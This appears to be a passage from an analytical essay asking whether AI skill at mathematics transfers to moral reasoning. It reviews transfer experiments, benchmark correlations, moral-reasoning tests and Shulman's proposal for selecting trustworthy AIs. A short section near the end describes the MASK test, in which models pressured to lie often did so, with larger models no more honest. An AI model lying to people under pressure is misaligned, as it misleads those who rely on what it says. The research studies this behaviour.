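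Even if the post is right, it does not support the inference from mathematics to morality. It accepts that no argument could persuade every possible mind and that intelligence does not imply human morality. It predicts that the pursuit of more intelligence will win out over other goals, and an AI with that goal might be indifferent to whether people survive.

Other contributors look for morality in how an AI pursues its goals. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* accepts that Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" makes a strong case about final goals, but finds the case weaker for how an AI pursues them. In the discussion of *Beliefs Are Chosen To Serve Goals*, a commenter suggests that cooperation would be a "moral truth" for agents whose whole world was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player gains by cheating in any single round, but both do better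 if they cooperate throughout than if both cheat. Cooperating can be in a player's interest if the game has no known end. But cooperation does not have to emerge, because a player whose opponent always cheats only loses by cooperating. As Armstrong notes, an AI that cooperated to serve some other goal would stop once cooperation no longer served that goal.

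## What measurements show about skill carrying over from mathematics

An AI can be right about mathematics and wrong about morality, or about whether it is raining in Paris. Its skill at mathematics might still be evidence that it is right about other things, just as a person's height is a fair guide to their weight even though some tall people are light. Researchers can test this weaker claim by training a model on mathematics and seeing what else improves, or by comparing many models to see whether those that do well at mathematics also do well at other things.

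### Training a model on mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open-weight models (models anyone can download) that developers had trained further to improve their reasoning. They compared each model with the one it started from on twelve tests. Four tests covered mathematics, and four covered other kinds of reasoning, such as coding, planning and graduate-level science. The last four, which they call "non-reasoning" tests, covered conversation, following instructions, common sense about time and telling facts from made-up claims.

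For each test, they divided the change in score by the original score, then averaged the results within each group of tests *g*:

$$\Delta R_g = \text{average over the tests in } g \text{ of } \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{\text{old score}}$$

Their Transferability Index compares this gain with the gain in mathematics:

$$\mathrm{TI}_g = \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}} \times 100$$

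An index of 50 means that the model's relative gain on the other tests was half its relative gain in mathematics. A negative index means that it got better at mathematics and worse at the other tests.

Huan and colleagues list the index for fifteen models. Nine learned by imitating worked solutions. All nine got worse on the non-reasoning tests, with indices from −3.1 to −166.3, although eight improved on other reasoning. The other six learned by reinforcement learning, without worked solutions to copy. All six improved on other reasoning, and five also improved on the non-reasoning tests.

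This comparison is somewhat biased against imitation. Seven of the nine imitation models started from versions already trained to follow instructions, so they had more ability to lose. All six reinforcement-learning models started from versions without that training.

A controlled experiment removes the difference. Huan and colleagues took one raw model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and trained copies of it on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy imitated solutions by a larger model, after the researchers had thrown out those with wrong final answers. Another learned by reinforcement, with a reward for each correct final answer. The average scores, in per cent, were:

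| | Original | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 where this table has 51.0, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0.)

Both copies became much better at mathematics, but only the reinforcement copy improved on the non-reasoning tests. Its average relative gain was 176% in mathematics and 52% on those tests, which gives an index of about 29. However, nearly nine-tenths of the 52% came from a single conversation test, on which the copy's score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. Without that test, the index would be about 5.

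The index can also make a model look worse than it is, because it divides by the model's gain in mathematics. A third copy, which imitated answers that the larger model had given without thinking at length, gained very little in mathematics. Its index was −250, compared with −41 for the first imitation copy, even though it lost less on the non-reasoning tests.

Some of the lower scores may reflect a change in how the model answers rather than a loss of knowledge. The imitation model's score for telling facts from inventions fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. Guessing on a yes-or-no test would get about half the answers right, so the model had probably stopped answering in the form the marking program expected. Huan and colleagues found other signs of such a change. When they asked for a resignation email, the imitation model's reply contained 158 words or parts of words that the original model ranked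 differently, including many uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively", compared with 14 in the reinforcement model's reply.

### Whether the mathematics or the habit carries over

*Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of training a model in mathematics: training on more mathematical text, on questions and answers from science and engineering, on short solutions, on long solutions that include checks of earlier steps, and by reinforcement learning.

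Training on short solutions gave the worst results. Two models trained to imitate them each scored lower on six of eight general reasoning tests, according to the published scores, though the paper's text gives the counts as seven and eight. Training on mathematical text gave better results, raising one model's scores on six of the eight tests and another's on four.

Training a model called LIMO to imitate long solutions to just 817 mathematics problems improved its scores on all six general reasoning tests. Its score on a set of logic puzzles rose from 26.4% to 44.5%. Its answers also became much longer, growing on another logic test from about 400 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 2,300.

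To test whether the length of the solutions mattered, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten the solutions used to train a similar model, s1.1. The original s1.1 had improved on five of the six tests, but a model trained on the shortened solutions scored below its starting point on five of the six. GPT-4o may have made the solutions worse in other ways, but the result suggests that models mainly learned a habit of working longer and checking their steps.

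This would explain why the two studies seem to disagree about LIMO and s1.1, since checking every step helps with a logic puzzle but gets in the way of a short email. Zhou and colleagues gave the models only reasoning tests and found broad gains. Huan and colleagues also found gains on reasoning, but they found losses on the non-reasoning tests, with indices of −6.7 for LIMO and −37 for the large version of s1.1.

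Reinforcement learning had mixed effects even on reasoning tasks. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, one mathematics model's score rose from 44.4% to 65.2% on graduate-level science questions but fell from 64.0% to 50.6% on writing code.

An AI that has learned to check its work may well make fewer mistakes in an argument about ethics. But checking helps only with mistakes that more thought can find, and checking the steps of an argument does not correct a false moral premise.

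### Topic and method

Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, looked more closely at what a new problem must share with the old ones for training to help. One method they used was double counting, or counting the same things in two ways and comparing the results. For instance, adding up how many handshakes each guest at a party took part in counts every handshake twice. The total is therefore even, so the number of guests who shook hands an odd number of times must also be even. The other method was to look for an invariant, a quantity that stays the same while other things change.

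Goudarzi and colleagues collected 2,000 problems, 500 for each combination of these two methods with two topics, probability and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting arrangements). When the test consisted of probability problems that need an invariant, one copy of a model trained on combinatorics problems that need an invariant (same method, different topic), and another trained on probability problems that need double counting (same topic, different method). They repeated this with each combination as the test, so that an unusually good set of training problems could not favour same-method or same-topic training overall.

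Models trained on problems that used the same method as the test problems scored 10.8 percentage points higher, on average across five models, than when trained on problems on the same topic. In a second experiment, with different topics and methods, the difference was 14.3 points. Training on the same topic sometimes lowered scores, and in the first experiment it lowered those of one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on all four tests. Similar wording can't explain the result, because the problems on the same topic were worded more like the test problems.

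All of this was within mathematics, with small models and problems that an AI had written. If the finding extends further, how much mathematics helps in another subject should depend on which methods the two share. In ethics, philosophers look for counterexamples and derive contradictions much as mathematicians do, but they also weigh one person's interests against another's, and no kind of mathematical proof gives practice in that.

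### The general factor

Comparisons between models are much more encouraging. Epoch AI ranked models on 17 benchmarks and calculated how well each pair of rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median agreement was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two in mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. So a model that ranks highly in mathematics usually ranks highly in coding too.

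In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed a similar pattern in people. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which he attributed to a single general ability. To look for a general factor like this in AI models, researchers find the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one such sum accounts for about half the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method on 156 models and ten benchmarks, and found that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation.

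These results are compatible with no transfer. Towns with more dentists also have more florists because large towns have more of both, but gaining a dentist doesn't bring a town another florist. Similarly, a company with more money and computing power can improve its model's mathematics and coding separately.

A simple model shows how strong the correlation could be. Let *S* stand for everything a company spends on its AI in general, and let *m* and *c* stand for whatever affects only mathematics or only coding:

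$$\text{mathematics} = S + m \qquad\qquad \text{coding} = S + c$$

If *S*, *m* and *c* vary independently, and *m* and *c* vary equally, the correlation between the two scores is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(S)}{\text{Var}(S) + \text{Var}(m)}$$

where Var measures how much a quantity varies from one AI to another. If Var(*S*) is 9 and Var(*m*) is 1, the correlation is 0.9. Yet extra training in mathematics raises only *m*, and leaves the coding score exactly where it was.

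Epoch AI describes these possibilities as two worlds. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers improve all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

Epoch AI finds a little evidence for the contingent world in a second, weaker pattern. Some models do unusually well at office tasks and operating a computer, but unusually badly at advanced mathematics and vision. Epoch AI calls this pattern "Claudiness" because the five models that showed it most were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding tasks that a model carries out by itself, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI admits that the pattern is only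 borderline significant.

The general factor may also be getting weaker. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, followed four benchmarks over time. One factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% once companies began to release models specialised for reasoning. The 64% figure comes from just four models, so it is at most a hint. Krakauer also distinguishes a general factor, which is a statistical summary of the scores, from a general ability that causes them. The benchmarks establish that the factor exists, but training experiments like those of Huan and colleagues test more directly whether a general ability causes the scores.

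A mathematics score is therefore useful evidence about a model developed in the usual way, because it suggests how much the company has invested in it overall. It is weaker evidence about a model trained mainly to do mathematics.

### Mathematics scores and tests of moral reasoning

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, analysed the answers of 4,272 older open models to a multiple-choice examination in 56 subjects, including some about morality. The median correlation between subjects was 0.916. They then ranked the models by estimated general ability and compared that ranking with the ranking in each subject. College mathematics matched it least, at 0.442. "Moral disputes" matched almost perfectly, and "moral scenarios" matched at 0.901.

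College mathematics appears to be the worst subject for judging a model's general ability, but the questions were hard for these models, so guessing probably blurred the ranking. About 98% of the models were variants that members of the public had made from a small number of originals, so they were less varied than you would expect from their number.

*MoReBench* (2025) reached a different result with leading models. It gave them moral dilemmas and marked their reasoning against criteria written by people. The models' scores on a mathematics competition, a coding test and a general examination largely failed to predict how well they did on the dilemmas. The models met 85.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful outcomes but only 64.9% of those about the logical process of moral reasoning, which is the part one might expect mathematics to help with most.

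Given the formula above, the two studies could both be right. Xie and colleagues included models ranging from very weak to fairly strong, so *S* varied a great deal. Leading models are more alike. If Var(*S*) fell from 9 to 1, the correlation would fall from 0.9 to 0.5, even if the relationship between the abilities stayed the same. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures, since models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

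*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) disputes the low scores, arguing that models know a lot about morality and that even some smaller ones reason well when researchers draw out their abilities better. If so, the MoReBench scores partly reflect how the questions were asked.

A high score on any of these tests means the AI agrees with the people who wrote the answers or the criteria, which is worth knowing if the AI will advise people. A moral realist would add that those who wrote them might be wrong, and none of these studies can show whether they are.

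### One model on two tests

GPT-6 Astra gets nearly everything right on the hardest part of FrontierMath, but its reported score with tools is 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, which has about 2,500 questions written by experts in many subjects. The gap of some 40 points does not necessarily measure how much worse Astra is outside mathematics.

The two percentages can't be compared directly, though, because a percentage depends on how hard the questions are as well as on how good the model is. Humanity's Last Exam includes only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong. Its answer key may also contain errors, as FrontierMath's did.

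About two-fifths of the examination is mathematics. Astra could have scored 57.2% overall by answering all of those questions correctly and only about 27% of the others, or by doing equally well in every subject. Only a breakdown by subject could show which it did.

One could try to put both tests on a common scale by estimating their difficulty from the scores of many models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this and assumes that a single number describes each model's capability. That number predicts most scores well. But anyone asking whether a model is better at mathematics than at other things can't start by assuming that it has only one level of ability. The paper acknowledges that a model may be ahead in coding and behind in another area.

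### Facts, confidence and honesty

A model can also be good at reasoning and unreliable about plain facts. In April 2025, OpenAI published results for two of its reasoning models on a set of questions about people. The newer model, o3, was better at mathematics than its predecessor, o1. On the questions about people, it gave more correct answers (59%, compared with 47%) but also more false ones (33%, compared with 16%), because it declined to answer less often. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a false answer does.

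Calibration is different from accuracy. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A student who expects 60% in an examination and gets 60% is better calibrated than one who is certain of every answer and gets 90%. FrontierMath does not penalise wrong guesses, so a model can rank first even if its confidence gives no indication of when it is likely to be wrong.

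Honesty is different again, because a model may have the right answer and say something else. In 2025, Richard Ren and colleagues built MASK, a test in which a model is asked a question neutrally and then pressured to lie about the answer. Larger models answered the neutral questions more accurately, but they were not more honest under pressure. Step 5 of the inference concerns an AI's beliefs, but people who rely on an AI have only what it tells them, so they would also need it to be honest.

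### Mathematical training in people

Research on "far transfer", meaning improvement in a subject unlike the one practised, gives little support to teachers' long-standing hope that learning mathematics improves the mind in general. Fernand Gobet and Giovanni Sala combined the results of many experiments on chess, music and memory training, and found little or no effect on unrelated skills when the comparison group had also done something engaging. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, begin their paper by saying that neuroscience has demonstrated a general benefit from learning mathematics. Mathematics lessons last for years and may do more than a course of memory exercises, but this is hard to test because researchers can't randomly assign children to grow up without mathematics.

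Skill with numbers may help people defend what they already believe. Dan Kahan and colleagues showed Americans an easily misread table of results. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers usually read it correctly. When the same figures were about gun control, those people were the most divided along political lines, apparently because they looked harder for the correct reading when the obvious one went against their side. Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results, so the effect is not established.

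### Shulman's proposal

If skill carries over from some subjects to others, people might be able to use this to find an AI they can trust about ethics. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan by Carl Shulman, who writes about the future of AI. Designers would train several very capable AIs to reason in different ways, such as by giving a lot of weight to intuitions, simple theories, judgements about particular cases or general principles. The designers would then see which AI did best on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting, and would trust it on questions that nobody can check.

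Bentham's Bulldog thinks this may be the most promising plan for getting AI to do philosophy, though he is less confident here than in his earlier argument that a superintelligence would act morally. He gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. He also notes that good scientific reasoning may mostly consist of fitting simple theories to data, which may be the wrong way to do ethics.

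Suppose the designers have two AIs, Alpha and Beta. Both get 96 out of 100 on a mathematics test, with the same four mistakes. Alpha puts principles first and thinks we ought to kill one person to save five, while Beta puts judgements about cases first and thinks we ought not to. The designers can't use the test scores to choose between them, and a thousand more mathematics problems won't help if the two AIs keep giving the same answers.

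Now suppose that Alpha beats Beta on the checkable questions. Before the test, the designers thought each was equally likely to be the better one at ethics. Let *p* be the probability that whichever is better at ethics also wins on checkable questions. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Alpha is better at ethics is now

$$\frac{0.5 \times p}{0.5 \times p + 0.5 \times (1 - p)} = p$$

Alpha's victory is good evidence if *p* is 0.8, but if *p* is 0.5, even a large victory is no evidence. The plan therefore depends on *p*, which nobody can measure directly because doing so would require an answer key for ethics.

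Designers could estimate something similar in other subjects. They could choose an AI by its mathematics alone and then test whether it also forecasts elections or diagnoses diseases better than the AIs they rejected. If AIs chosen this way did better in other subjects, especially ones very unlike mathematics, it would be more reasonable to expect the same in ethics. Better results in physics alone would not make that expectation more reasonable.

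The most useful checkable questions would be ones that bring out the difference between Alpha and Beta. Forecasting could supply them, because forecasters often have to decide whether to follow a general rule or make an exception for an unusual case. If Alpha's preference for rules regularly led to better forecasts, that would count in favour of the preference, though someone would still have to argue that moral exceptions are like exceptions in forecasting.

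Even this test would fail if the two AIs reasoned in the same way and differed only in their starting intuitions. Bentham's Bulldog himself raises the possibility that getting ethics right may require starting with the right intuitions. Alpha might find it obvious that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, while Beta might find it obvious that it matters less. They could still agree about every theorem, experiment and election.
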